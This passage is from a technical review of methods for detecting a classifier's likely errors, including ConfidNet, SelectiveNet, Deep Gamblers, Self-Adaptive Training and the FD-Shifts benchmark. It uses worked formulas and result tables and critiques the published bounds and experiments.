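| Bayes noise | Average of 1 − max(*η*, 1 − *η*) over the accepted inputs | Errors that even the best classifier would make |
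| Approximation error | Average of \|*η*ₕ − *η*\| over the accepted inputs | Distance between this classifier and the best one |
| Ranking error | best(*c*) − acc(*c*) | Ranking regret |
| Statistical noise | A constant times √(log(1/δ)/*n*) | Chance variation in a test on *n* examples, with confidence 1 − δ |
| Residual slack | Optimisation error plus the effect of distribution shift | Imperfect training and changes in the data |

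The statistical term can matter in practice. With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, an average can be off by about 1.5 percentage points, by the inequality used in the proof. The uncertainty is larger at low coverage, because selective accuracy is then computed from fewer examples.

The approximation term does not measure what it is meant to. When the classifier predicts class 1, *η*ₕ equals *η*, so the term is zero whether the prediction is good or bad. When it predicts class 0, *η*ₕ equals 1 − *η*. If the input certainly belongs to class 0, *η* is 0, so this correct prediction has *η*ₕ = 1 and the term takes its largest possible value, 1. Swapping the names of the two classes would change it to zero. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, gives the same formula.

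The mistake also makes the bound false. Suppose a classifier always predicts class 1 on inputs that each have a 0.2 chance of belonging to class 1. Its accuracy is 20% at every coverage, while the oracle's is 100% at 20% coverage, so the gap there is 0.80. The Bayes noise term as printed is 0.20, the approximation and ranking terms are both zero, and the remaining terms vanish with enough data and no shift. The terms therefore sum to 0.20, but the bound requires at least 0.80.

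Replacing the term with max(*η*, 1 − *η*) − *η*ₕ makes the bound hold. The new term is zero when the classifier picks the more probable class and positive when it doesn't. In the example it equals 0.60, which brings the total to the required 0.80. However, the bound now counts some losses twice. Averaged over the accepted inputs, Bayes noise and the new term add up to the selective error, which is already at least as large as the gap. For the sharp and blurred photographs at 50% coverage, the softmax score has a selective error of 0.14 and a ranking regret of 0.09, which add up to 0.23, although the gap is only 0.14.

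The double counting disappears if one averages the noise and approximation terms over the inputs that the best possible detector would accept. The two terms then total 0.05, and adding the ranking regret of 0.09 gives exactly 0.14. This works at any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy. At higher coverage, even the best possible detector has to accept some errors, so one has to subtract its error rate.

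### Experiments on label noise and model capacity

These problems don't affect the paper's measurements, because Rabanser and Papernot computed the gap directly from accuracy at each coverage. They averaged the results over five training runs.

To study noise, they used "two moons", an artificial task in which a classifier separates two interlocking crescents of points. They raised the noise level from 0.1 to 0.33, 0.66 and 1.5, spreading the points so that the crescents overlapped. For real images, they used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that several people had relabelled, and compared the 10%, 25% and 50% of images on which the labellers disagreed most. More noise consistently lowered accuracy across the coverage levels, and they conclude that noise accounts for a substantial part of the gap.

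The two moons support this conclusion better than the photographs do. Where the crescents overlap, points in the same place belong to different classes, and no detector can tell them apart. People may disagree about a small photograph because it is ambiguous or because some of them looked carelessly. A classifier can do badly on such images for reasons that a better detector would pick up.

If 10% of the labels in a two-class task are flipped at random and the classifier is otherwise perfect, every prediction has the same 0.9 chance of matching its label. The best possible AUROC is then 0.5, and every detector has an excess AURC of 0.095. That is higher than the 0.065 Rabanser and Papernot report on CIFAR-100 for an ensemble that averages the outputs of five small convolutional networks trained from different starting points.

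To study capacity, they compared logistic regression, which can separate the moons only with a straight line, with a small neural network that can separate them with a curve. On CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, they compared a small convolutional network with the much deeper ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. The more capable models came closer to the oracle on all three tasks.

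The gap varies widely between settings. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet-50 had an excess AURC of 0.003 with a rescaled softmax score. On Stanford Cars, the small network had an excess AURC of 0.166, even with a training method designed for abstaining. These two results differ in data, network and method, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Even where only the network changes, a more capable network could narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes, even if the detector ranked them no better. Excess AURC subtracts the oracle's AURC, but it still depends on accuracy. A detector that guesses at random has an excess AURC of 0.18 when the classifier is 80% accurate and 0.05 when it is 95% accurate.

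A classifier's limited capacity doesn't limit detectors either. When the noise is low and logistic regression separates the two moons with a straight line, the tips of the crescents fall on the wrong side. The predictions there are almost certainly wrong, and a detector with a curved boundary could find nearly all of them. These errors count as ranking regret in the two-part split. But switching the predicted labels of the flagged points would also turn logistic regression into a nearly perfect classifier, so the sensible remedy is a better model. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that a more capable network often improves both approximation and ranking, which makes it hard to say which improvement closed the gap.

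### Using a trained detector to estimate the room

Since the probability that the classifier is correct is unknown, Rabanser and Papernot suggest another way to test whether the softmax score can be improved. They train a second network to predict the classifier's loss, treat the softmax score as a probability of being correct, and compare the squared errors of the two. If the second network predicts the classifier's errors no better than the softmax score does, the softmax ranking should already be close to the best possible.

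This is sound if the second network is good enough. Let *A* be the largest reduction in squared error that any detector could achieve. Ranking regret at coverage *c* is then at most

$$\sqrt{2A/c}$$

The paper's proof drops a division by the coverage *c*, so the printed bound, √(2*A*) at every coverage, can fail when coverage is low. For the sharp and blurred photographs, *A* is 0.019, and the corrected bound at 50% coverage is 0.27, three times the actual regret of 0.09. The bound is therefore useful mainly when *A* is small.

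A large *A* doesn't prove that the ranking is bad, because an overconfident score can have a large squared error and still rank the predictions correctly. Rabanser and Papernot nevertheless treat any clear advantage as a sign of misranking.

They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train the loss predictor, which received the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. After each pass through the data, they measured how much the predictor's advantage had changed since the first pass. It hardly changed on CIFAR-10, grew considerably on CIFAR-100, and grew most on Stanford Cars. The advantage also grew when they first recalibrated the softmax score with a single scaling factor, which makes overconfidence a less likely explanation, though this simple correction can't rule it out. The results suggest that training a detector on hidden features could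 help on the two harder data sets but would help little on CIFAR-10. However, squared error doesn't measure how many more mistakes the detector would catch.

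## How do trained detectors work, and what did their authors report?

Unlike the abnormality module, the detectors that researchers built from 2018 on learn from a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. Some methods add a small network, called a head, that estimates how reliable each prediction is. Others train the classifier from the start with an option to abstain.

Most of these researchers reported gains over the softmax score. Some of the methods also change the classifier, so it is harder to tell how much of each gain came from better detection. All the methods have few errors to learn from, because classifiers make few errors on their training data.

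### Predicting the probability of the true class

An error can get a high softmax score because the score is the largest class probability, even when that class is wrong. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed instead using the probability of the correct class, which they call the true-class probability. If the ape-and-bear classifier gives a photograph of a bear a probability of 0.9 for "ape" and 0.1 for "bear", the softmax score is 0.9 and the true-class probability is 0.1. The two are equal when the prediction is right.

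With *K* classes, a high or low enough true-class probability shows whether the prediction was right:

- Above 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2 between them. None can have a higher probability, so the prediction is right.
- Below 1/*K*, some other class must have a higher probability, because the largest of *K* probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 1/*K*. The prediction is therefore wrong.

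Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. With three classes and a true-class probability of 0.40, it is right if the other probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if one of them is 0.45. Corbière and colleagues found that the true-class probabilities of right and wrong predictions hardly overlapped on CIFAR-10.

No detector can use this separation directly, because computing the true-class probability requires the correct label. They therefore trained a head, ConfidNet, to predict it from the input. They first train the classifier as usual and then freeze it. ConfidNet takes the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer, passes it through five layers of its own and produces a number *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1. Its loss is the average squared difference from the true-class probability:

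$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(s(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here *p*ᵧ is the classifier's probability for the correct label *y*. The second stage of ConfidNet's training copies the classifier's earlier layers and adjusts the copy to improve the confidence estimate. The original layers still make the predictions, so the predictions don't change, and ConfidNet and the softmax score rank the same right and wrong answers.

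For every correct prediction, ConfidNet's training target is the softmax score. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 95.6% of its training images right, so ConfidNet could learn where to differ from the baseline only from the other 4.4%.

### What ConfidNet gained

Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on digits, house numbers (SVHN), the two CIFAR sets and CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel.

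| Task and network | AUPR for errors, softmax score | AUPR for errors, ConfidNet | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 37.7% | 57.4% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.1% | 45.9% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 48.2% | 50.7% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
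| CamVid, SegNet | 48.5% | 50.5% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

ConfidNet beat the softmax baseline in all six comparisons, but the gains outside MNIST were small. AUROC rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct CIFAR-10 predictions, the softmax score also accepts 47.5% of the errors, and ConfidNet accepts 44.9%. At the equivalent threshold on CIFAR-100, ConfidNet catches about five more of every hundred errors. The large AUPR gains on MNIST are based on fewer than 300 errors per classifier, because the classifiers were more than 97% accurate on a test set of 10,000 digits.

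Adjusting the copied layers accounted for part of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet reached an AUPR of 72.7% without this step, only 0.7 points above the softmax baseline.

### Is right-or-wrong a better target?

The obvious alternative is to train the head on a label of 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In theory this is the better target, because an ideal head would then output the correctness probability *η*ₕ(*x*). A head trained on the true-class probability would instead learn its average over the labels that the input might have:

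$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(Y=k \mid x)\, p_k(x)$$

This average can put inputs in the wrong order even if the classifier's probabilities are exact. Suppose one picture has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The first prediction is more likely to be right, but the averages are 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44 for the first picture and 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 for the second, so a perfectly trained head would score the second higher. A head trained on right-or-wrong labels would put them in the correct order, with scores of 0.60 and 0.55.

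In the experiments, training on the true-class probability still worked better than training on right-or-wrong labels. AUPR for errors was 49.9% against 48.0% on CIFAR-10, and 50.5% against 49.0% on CamVid. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the finer target helps when errors are scarce. A correct prediction with a probability of 0.55 gets a target of 0.55, but it gets the same right-or-wrong label as one with a probability of 0.99. With limited data, the extra information in the probability can outweigh the flaw in the ordering. The right-or-wrong head also beat the softmax score on both data sets, and on CIFAR-10 it achieved more than half of ConfidNet's gain over softmax.

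### Learning when to pay for hints

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a confidence head together with the classifier. They compare their method to an exam in which students may ask for hints for a small penalty to their marks. A student who asks for more hints is less sure of the answers.

Their head, the confidence branch, outputs a number *s* between 0 and 1. During training, the method mixes the classifier's probabilities with the correct answer, so the true-class probability *p*ᵧ becomes *s p*ᵧ + (1 − *s*). The loss has one part for the classification and one for the hints:

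$$L = -\log\bigl(s\,p_y + 1 - s\bigr) - \lambda \log s$$

At *s* = 1, there is no hint and no penalty. As *s* approaches 0, the classification loss disappears, but the penalty, which is scaled by *λ*, grows without limit.

For a given true-class probability, setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest value of *s*:

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}\right)$$

With *λ* = 0.1, a hint doesn't reduce the total loss once the true-class probability is above 0.91. When that probability is 0.2, the best *s* is 0.11, which cuts the total loss from 1.61 to 0.31. The best *s* rises with the true-class probability until it reaches 1, so the confidence branch and ConfidNet estimate closely related quantities, and both must do so from the input alone.

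The simple version of this loss had two problems. First, *s* often drifted to 1 for every example as training went on. DeVries and Taylor therefore set a target, usually 0.3, for the average of −log *s*. The method penalizes hints less when the average is below the target and more when it is above. Second, the network could reduce its loss on hard examples by taking the answer instead of learning to classify them. To prevent this, they allowed hints on only half of the examples in each batch.

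The gains DeVries and Taylor reported are for detecting novel inputs. With a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of other images was 92.9% with the softmax score and 95.7% with the confidence branch. They used misclassified images to choose a threshold for detecting novel inputs, but did not report whether the branch ranked errors better than the softmax score did. The results for the abnormality module also lack this comparison.

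### TCP_α and the music experiments

*TCP_α* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a recent version of ConfidNet from music recognition, keeps the frozen classifier and the squared-error loss but changes the target.

They object that a true-class probability between 1/*K* and 1/2 can come from either a right or a wrong prediction, and that this range widens as classes are added. Corbière and colleagues had also tried dividing the true-class probability by the softmax score, which gives every correct prediction a target of exactly 1. But a narrowly wrong prediction then gets a target close to 1. For example, if the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.48 and the true class 0.45, the target is 0.94.

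The new target adds a penalty for errors:

$$t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prediction is right} \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_y}{p_{\max} + p_y + \alpha} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here *p*ₘₐₓ is the softmax score and *α* is a non-negative constant. In an error, *p*ᵧ is below both *p*ₘₐₓ and 1/2, so the target is below 1/(2(1 + *α*)). With 12 classes and the recommended *α* = 1/*K*, this limit is 0.46, and the target for the narrow miss is 0.44 instead of 0.94.

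Singh and colleagues prove that a gap always separates the targets for right and wrong predictions, but the proof doesn't extend to the head's outputs. If the same kind of input is sometimes classified correctly and sometimes not, the head can only predict an average of the two targets. Plain right-or-wrong labels have a gap of 1, wider than any that TCP_α can produce, so the gap can't explain any advantage of TCP_α over those labels.

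In the main test, a classifier identified ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, in 191 hours of concert recordings. It chose among 12 ragas for each 30-second segment and made about one error for every eight correct predictions. Singh and colleagues trained each head in two ways. Ordinary training left the proportion of errors unchanged. Balanced training put about 20 errors into every batch of 64, reusing them as needed, and gave more weight to classes with few errors.

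| Score | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, balanced training | AUPR for errors, ordinary training | AUPR for errors, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 85.1% | 97.4% | 25.4% | 83.1% |
| True-class probability divided by softmax score | 81.7% | 92.7% | 32.6% | 76.0% |
| TCP_α | 91.3% | 99.5% | 74.3% | 96.0% |

The softmax score, which needs no extra training, had an AUROC of 83.6% and an AUPR of 50.6%. The gains over this baseline are far larger than ConfidNet's on images. The training method mattered at least as much as the target, because the old target with balanced training beat TCP_α with ordinary training.

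The experiments are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that a graded target is richer than right-or-wrong labels. A head trained on right-or-wrong labels reached an AUPR of only 25.9%. But at *α* = 5, every error's target is below 0.083, so TCP_α is nearly a right-or-wrong label, and a head trained on it with balanced training still reached 90.4%. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the loss and the way the batches were built. A positive *α* also didn't always help. AUROC was 97.4% at *α* = 0 and lower at four of the six positive values.

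The near-perfect result is also open to doubt, because Singh and colleagues don't report whether segments of one concert could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, the head might have learned which recordings the classifier gets wrong instead of what makes a prediction unreliable. On Saraga, a separate collection of recordings, the head's AUROC fell to 62.6%, well below the softmax score's 80.6%, which fits this explanation. Training the head further on 5% of the labelled Saraga segments raised its AUROC to 98.2%, but this could also reflect overlap between recordings. A real change in recording conditions could produce the same drop and recovery.

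The comparison with the softmax score may also be uneven. For all five scores that need no trained head, the share of errors accepted at the standard threshold is a multiple of 0.25%, as it would be with 400 errors. None of the trained heads in the same table has a share that is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests that the two groups of results come from different test sets.

In a second test, the classifier labelled vocal ornaments moment by moment in recordings of one singer. Singh and colleagues kept the settings from the raga experiment rather than tuning them to this task. AUROC rose from 77.1% with the softmax score to 95.8% with TCP_α, while training on right-or-wrong labels gave 92.9%. They also report that rejecting about 20% of the moments raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, from 0.69 to about 0.95. This is hard to reconcile with their error counts,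 which suggest that 31% of the predictions are wrong. At that rate, rejecting 20% would leave at least 14% errors among the rest. A macro-F1 of 0.95 would require those errors to be concentrated in a few classes, or the test recordings to contain fewer errors than the counts suggest.

### SelectiveNet's selection head

A frozen classifier was trained to do well on every input, including those the system will later reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that this wastes effort. They compare two students preparing for an exam that covers ten topics, where each student will answer only five questions. The student who studies the five easiest topics should do better than the one who studies all ten.

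SelectiveNet has a shared body and three heads. The prediction head classifies the input, and the selection head outputs a number *g* between 0 and 1, where 1 means accept. The loss for these two heads is

$$L_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g_i}{\sum_i g_i} + 32\,\max(0,\ c - \bar{g})^2$$

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the classification loss on example *i*, *c* is the target coverage and *ḡ* is the average of *g*. The first term is the average loss on accepted examples. The second term charges the network for accepting too few, because it could otherwise accept only the easiest examples.

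Suppose four pictures have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. Accepting them all gives an average loss of 0.6, and rejecting the last lowers it to 0.13. The network then accepts 75% of the pictures, so a target coverage of 70% adds no penalty. A target of 90% adds a penalty of 32 × 0.15² = 0.72, which is more than the 0.47 reduction in average loss.

The third head, an auxiliary one used only during training, classifies every training example regardless of coverage. Without it, the network would concentrate on part of the data before it had learned useful features, and might settle on the wrong part. The full loss gives equal weight to *L*ₛₑₗ and the auxiliary head's loss.

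SelectiveNet requires a separate network for each target coverage. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for 90% coverage had a selective error of 2.43%, compared with 2.89% for an ordinary network with the softmax score. At 70% coverage, the errors were 0.32% and 0.42%. Geifman and El-Yaniv list an error of 6.79% at full coverage for both methods, but they trained SelectiveNet only for targets from 70% to 95%. The 6.79% evidently comes from the ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether SelectiveNet's prediction heads were more accurate overall.

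### Deep Gamblers and the abstention class

*Deep Gamblers* (2019) adds abstention as one more class and borrows its loss from the theory of gambling. Think of a gambler who divides a stake among the classes and keeps the rest in reserve. A bet on the correct class pays *o* times the amount, the other bets are worthless, and the reserve keeps its value. The loss is the negative logarithm of what the gambler ends up with:

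$$L = -\log\bigl(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\bigr)$$

The payoff *o* lies between 1 and the number of classes. At 1, a bet can never return more than the reserve, so there is no reason to bet. When the payoff equals the number of classes, spreading the stake evenly over them returns as much as the reserve does, so there is no need to abstain.

For payoffs of up to 2, the gambler's best reserve is *o*(1 − *q*)/(*o* − 1), or the whole stake if this exceeds 1, where *q* is the chance that the most likely class is correct. With a payoff of 1.5, the reserve is 0.3 at *q* = 0.9, 0.6 at *q* = 0.8 and 1 at *q* = 2/3 or below. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) accepts the trained network's prediction if *o* times the largest class probability exceeds the abstention probability. With a payoff of 1.5 and ideal outputs, this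 rule accepts predictions when *q* is above 0.8. Using a different threshold on the abstention probability changes the coverage.

The best reserve falls steadily as *q* rises above 1/*o*, so with ideal training the abstention class would rank these inputs in the same order as exact softmax probabilities. Any gain must therefore come from how the loss affects real networks trained on limited data.

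### Self-Adaptive Training

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, also use an abstention class, but they add a direct signal for when to use it. Each training example has a target *t* for its labelled class, which starts at 1. After an initial period, every pass through the data updates it with the network's current probability for that class:

$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1\,p_y$$

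If the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.3, the target falls to 0.54 after ten updates and 0.39 after twenty. The loss then divides its weight between the labelled class and abstention:

$$L = -\bigl[t \log p_y + (1-t)\log p_{\text{abstain}}\bigr]$$

For a single example, the loss is lowest when the network assigns probability *t* to the labelled class and the remaining 1 − *t* to abstention. Because *t* is a running average of the true-class probability, the abstention output learns to predict one minus that average. This resembles ConfidNet, except that the detector learns while the classifier is still changing.

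Huang and colleagues compared their results on CIFAR-10 with the published results of the earlier methods. The table gives the selective error.

| Coverage | Softmax score | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
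| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.34% |

At 90% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training has a third fewer errors than the softmax score. At 70%, all the methods are within 0.11 points of one another, and Deep Gamblers does no better than the softmax score.

Huang and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% over earlier methods. The gap was largest on photographs of cats and dogs, where their method's selective error at 80% coverage was 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for SelectiveNet and 0.68% for the softmax score. On a test set of 5,000 pictures, these rates mean about 6, 14 and 27 errors among the 4,000 pictures kept.

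### Better detection or a better classifier?

At full coverage, where no detector is used, the error was 6.05% for Self-Adaptive Training and 6.79% for the network with the softmax score, or 605 and 679 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. Some of the gain at 90% coverage must therefore come from Self-Adaptive Training's more accurate classifier. This comparison omits SelectiveNet because its error at full coverage is unknown.

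| Method | Errors on all 10,000 pictures | Errors among the 9,000 accepted | Errors among the 1,000 flagged | Share of errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 679 | 260 | 419 | 62% |
| Deep Gamblers | 612 | 197 | 415 | 68% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 605 | 174 | 431 | 71% |

With Self-Adaptive Training, 86 fewer errors went undetected than with the softmax score. The classifier made 74 fewer errors, and the detector caught only 12 more. With Deep Gamblers, the classifier made 67 fewer errors and the detector caught four fewer.

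These counts leave open whether the detectors ranked any better. Catching as many errors from a smaller total means catching a larger share, as the last column shows. If the new training mainly removed easily detected errors, the remaining ones were harder to detect, and catching as many of them would be an achievement. If it mainly removed confident errors, the softmax score might have caught just as many on the new network.

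Huang and colleagues did not compare the abstention output with the softmax score of their own new network. They used only the softmax results that Geifman and El-Yaniv had published for an earlier network. Their results therefore show that the whole system improved, but not that the abstention output was a better confidence score. Other researchers later tested that directly.

### Too few errors to learn from

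A detector needs examples of the classifier's errors to learn from, but a large network can fit nearly all of its training data. The CIFAR-100 classifier used with ConfidNet got 95.6% of its training images right and only 66.0% of held-out images. Errors are therefore much rarer in the training data than in use, and they may be of a different kind. For example, an image that the network still gets wrong after many passes may be mislabeled.

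The mismatch also affects the softmax score. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a softmax threshold that accepted 70% of the training images, it accepted only 60% of the test images, because the network's scores were higher on images it had trained on. SelectiveNet accepted 77%, more than intended. Both mismatches are easy to correct, because setting the coverage requires only held-out images without labels. With 5,000 of them, the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use puts the coverage within 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence. Training a detector is harder because it requires labels that show which predictions were wrong.

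A lack of training errors can harm the confidence branch. The budget requires the network to use some hints, so when it gets every training example right, the branch starts giving low confidence to easy examples. DeVries and Taylor report that this quickly degrades the confidence estimates.

**Held-out data.** One remedy is to train the detector on examples that the classifier has not seen. Corbière and colleagues held out 10% of the data for this, which usually made ConfidNet worse. On the fully connected MNIST network, AUPR for errors fell from 57% to 33%, below the softmax score's 38%. It also fell slightly below the softmax score on the other MNIST network and on SVHN. An MNIST classifier that is more than 97% accurate makes fewer than 180 errors on 6,000 held-out digits, so the detector has few errors to learn from. A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave less data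 for training the classifier.

The exception was CIFAR-100, where AUPR rose from 73.7% to 73.9%. Its 5,000 held-out images contain about 1,700 errors, almost as many as the roughly 2,000 among the 45,000 training images. Holding out data therefore seems most promising when the classifier is not very accurate.

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, reduce the cost by putting the held-out data to use a second time. After ordinary training, they sort the held-out examples into those that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The correct ones join the training set for a further round of training. On the misclassified ones, an extra loss pushes the network's probabilities towards an even spread over all classes:

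$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{even}}$$

This method trains the classifier to be unsure about examples it got wrong, then uses the softmax score to detect errors. The aim is for the score to also be low on new inputs that resemble those examples. Choi and colleagues report that the method beat six other approaches by 2.3% across four data sets with distribution shift. However, it doesn't use the correct labels of the examples that the classifier most needs to learn. It also changes the classifier, so its effect on accuracy is again hard to separate from its effect on ranking.

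**Harder training examples.** DeVries and Taylor made the training images harder so that the classifier would keep making errors on them. Besides shifting and mirroring the images, they used Cutout, which masks random parts of each one. This needs no extra labels and leaves all the data for training the classifier. However, the branch then learns partly from errors caused by masking, which may differ from errors on ordinary images. Their tests used novel inputs, so the results don't show how well this method works for finding the classifier's errors.

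Self-Adaptive Training makes it harder for the network to fit every label. When Huang and colleagues randomly corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-10 training data, an ordinary network eventually fit nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. With moving targets, training accuracy stayed close to the share of clean data. Hard examples can thus keep a low target, which provides a training signal for the abstention class. The method works less well for very small networks, whose predictions are too poor to serve as targets.

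Balanced batches, as in the TCP_α experiments, reuse the existing errors and need no new data, but the result depends heavily on how the errors are repeated. When Singh and colleagues added copies of the errors to the training set, AUPR for errors fell from 74% to 30%, which they attribute to overfitting on the repeated examples. Yet their balanced batches also repeat each error, about 3.7 times for every pass through the correct predictions, and reached 96%. With about three errors for every correct prediction in a batch, AUPR dropped to 53%. They don't explain why two such similar ways of repeating errors had opposite effects, so it is hard to predict whether the method would work on another classifier.

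## Do trained detectors still win when tested on equal terms?

The researchers who proposed trained detectors each chose their own data sets, networks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet tested ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch against one another, although the three methods are closely related. They ran that comparison, and other groups have since run similar ones. A fair comparison is hard because a method that changes the classifier also changes which errors the classifier makes.

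### How AUROC can rise while more errors slip through

In the ten photographs from the first section, the predictions scored .90 and .60 are wrong, and AUROC is 0.75. Suppose a new training method leaves the ten scores unchanged but makes the classifier worse, so that it also gets the photographs at .70 and .65 wrong. The three lowest scores now all belong to errors, and AUROC rises to 0.92. But the user is worse off, because if the system accepts the nine highest-scoring predictions, three of them are wrong instead of one. AURC reflects the extra errors, worsening from 0.095 to 0.149.

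Training can also make a classifier more accurate while making its confidence scores worse at ranking right predictions above wrong ones. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, studied label smoothing, a common training method that moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Label smoothing often improves accuracy, but it consistently made selective classification worse across a range of large tasks and networks. Xia and colleagues explain that it lowers the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which makes the scores of right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart.

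Jaeger and colleagues found a case of the confound when they compared ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units in a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at test time, runs the network many times (50 here) and averages the softmax outputs. The class with the largest average probability is the prediction, and that probability is its confidence score.

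| Data set | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout-averaged softmax | 94.5% | 94.1% | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout-averaged softmax | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 |

ConfidNet has the better AUROC on both data sets, but dropout averaging lets fewer errors through because its predictions are more accurate, with about 200 fewer errors on the 9,000 CIFAR-100 test pictures. Among the 12 scores that Jaeger and colleagues tested with convolutional networks, ConfidNet ranked first on CIFAR-100 by AUROC and sixth by AURC. A few confident errors can distort AURC, but that doesn't seem to explain the result here, because dropout averaging also has the better (lower) AUGRC. Calculated from the accuracies and AUROCs, AUGRC on CIFAR-100 is about 0.057 for ConfidNet and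 0.053 for dropout averaging, and dropout averaging is also slightly better on CIFAR-10.

ConfidNet did not cause the lower accuracy, since its head doesn't change the classifier's predictions. The comparison shows which complete system is preferable, but it doesn't show that ConfidNet ranks predictions badly. Testing that requires comparing both scores on the same classifier. Jaeger and colleagues also report the softmax score of a CIFAR-100 network with the same 73.3% accuracy, evidently the one ConfidNet used. That softmax score had an AURC of 77.4 and an AUROC of 87.3%, so ConfidNet improved on the softmax score of its own network.

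In the main results of Jaeger and colleagues, however, the softmax score has an AURC of 70.2 on CIFAR-100, better than ConfidNet's 72.7. They used validation images to decide whether to train each method's network with dropout. They chose dropout for ConfidNet but not for the softmax score, whose network reached 75.1% accuracy. Which method does better on this data set therefore depends on which classifier the softmax score comes from.

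### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses six image data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the SVHN house numbers, BREEDS (animals and objects in 13 broad groups), iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras) and CAMELYON (tissue scans that may show a tumour). The classifiers are convolutional networks, ranging from a small one for the house numbers to ResNet-50 for BREEDS, iWildCam and CAMELYON.

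The table gives AURC times 1,000 on familiar test images. A value of 62.3 means the selective error, averaged over all coverage levels, was 6.23%. Most values are averages over five training runs. CAMELYON has ten runs because its results varied a lot, and BREEDS has two.

| Data set | Softmax score | Dropout-averaged softmax | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, abstention output | Confidence branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
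| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

All three trained detectors beat the ordinary softmax score on CIFAR-10, a dataset also used in their original papers. None beat it on iWildCam, BREEDS or CIFAR-100.

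ConfidNet's worst result was on iWildCam. For a classifier that is 76% accurate, perfect ordering would give an AURC of about 31 and random ordering 240. The softmax score got 62.3, which is fairly close to perfect, while ConfidNet got 143, about halfway between perfect and random. The difference in classifiers doesn't explain this gap, because the softmax score still got 69.0 on a network as accurate as ConfidNet's. ConfidNet also had a lower AUROC, at 70.8% compared with 89.1% for the softmax score.

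It is unclear why ConfidNet failed on iWildCam. Jaeger and colleagues trained its head for only eight passes through the images, compared with 220 on CIFAR. But they used just four passes on CAMELYON, where ConfidNet did very well, so short training alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

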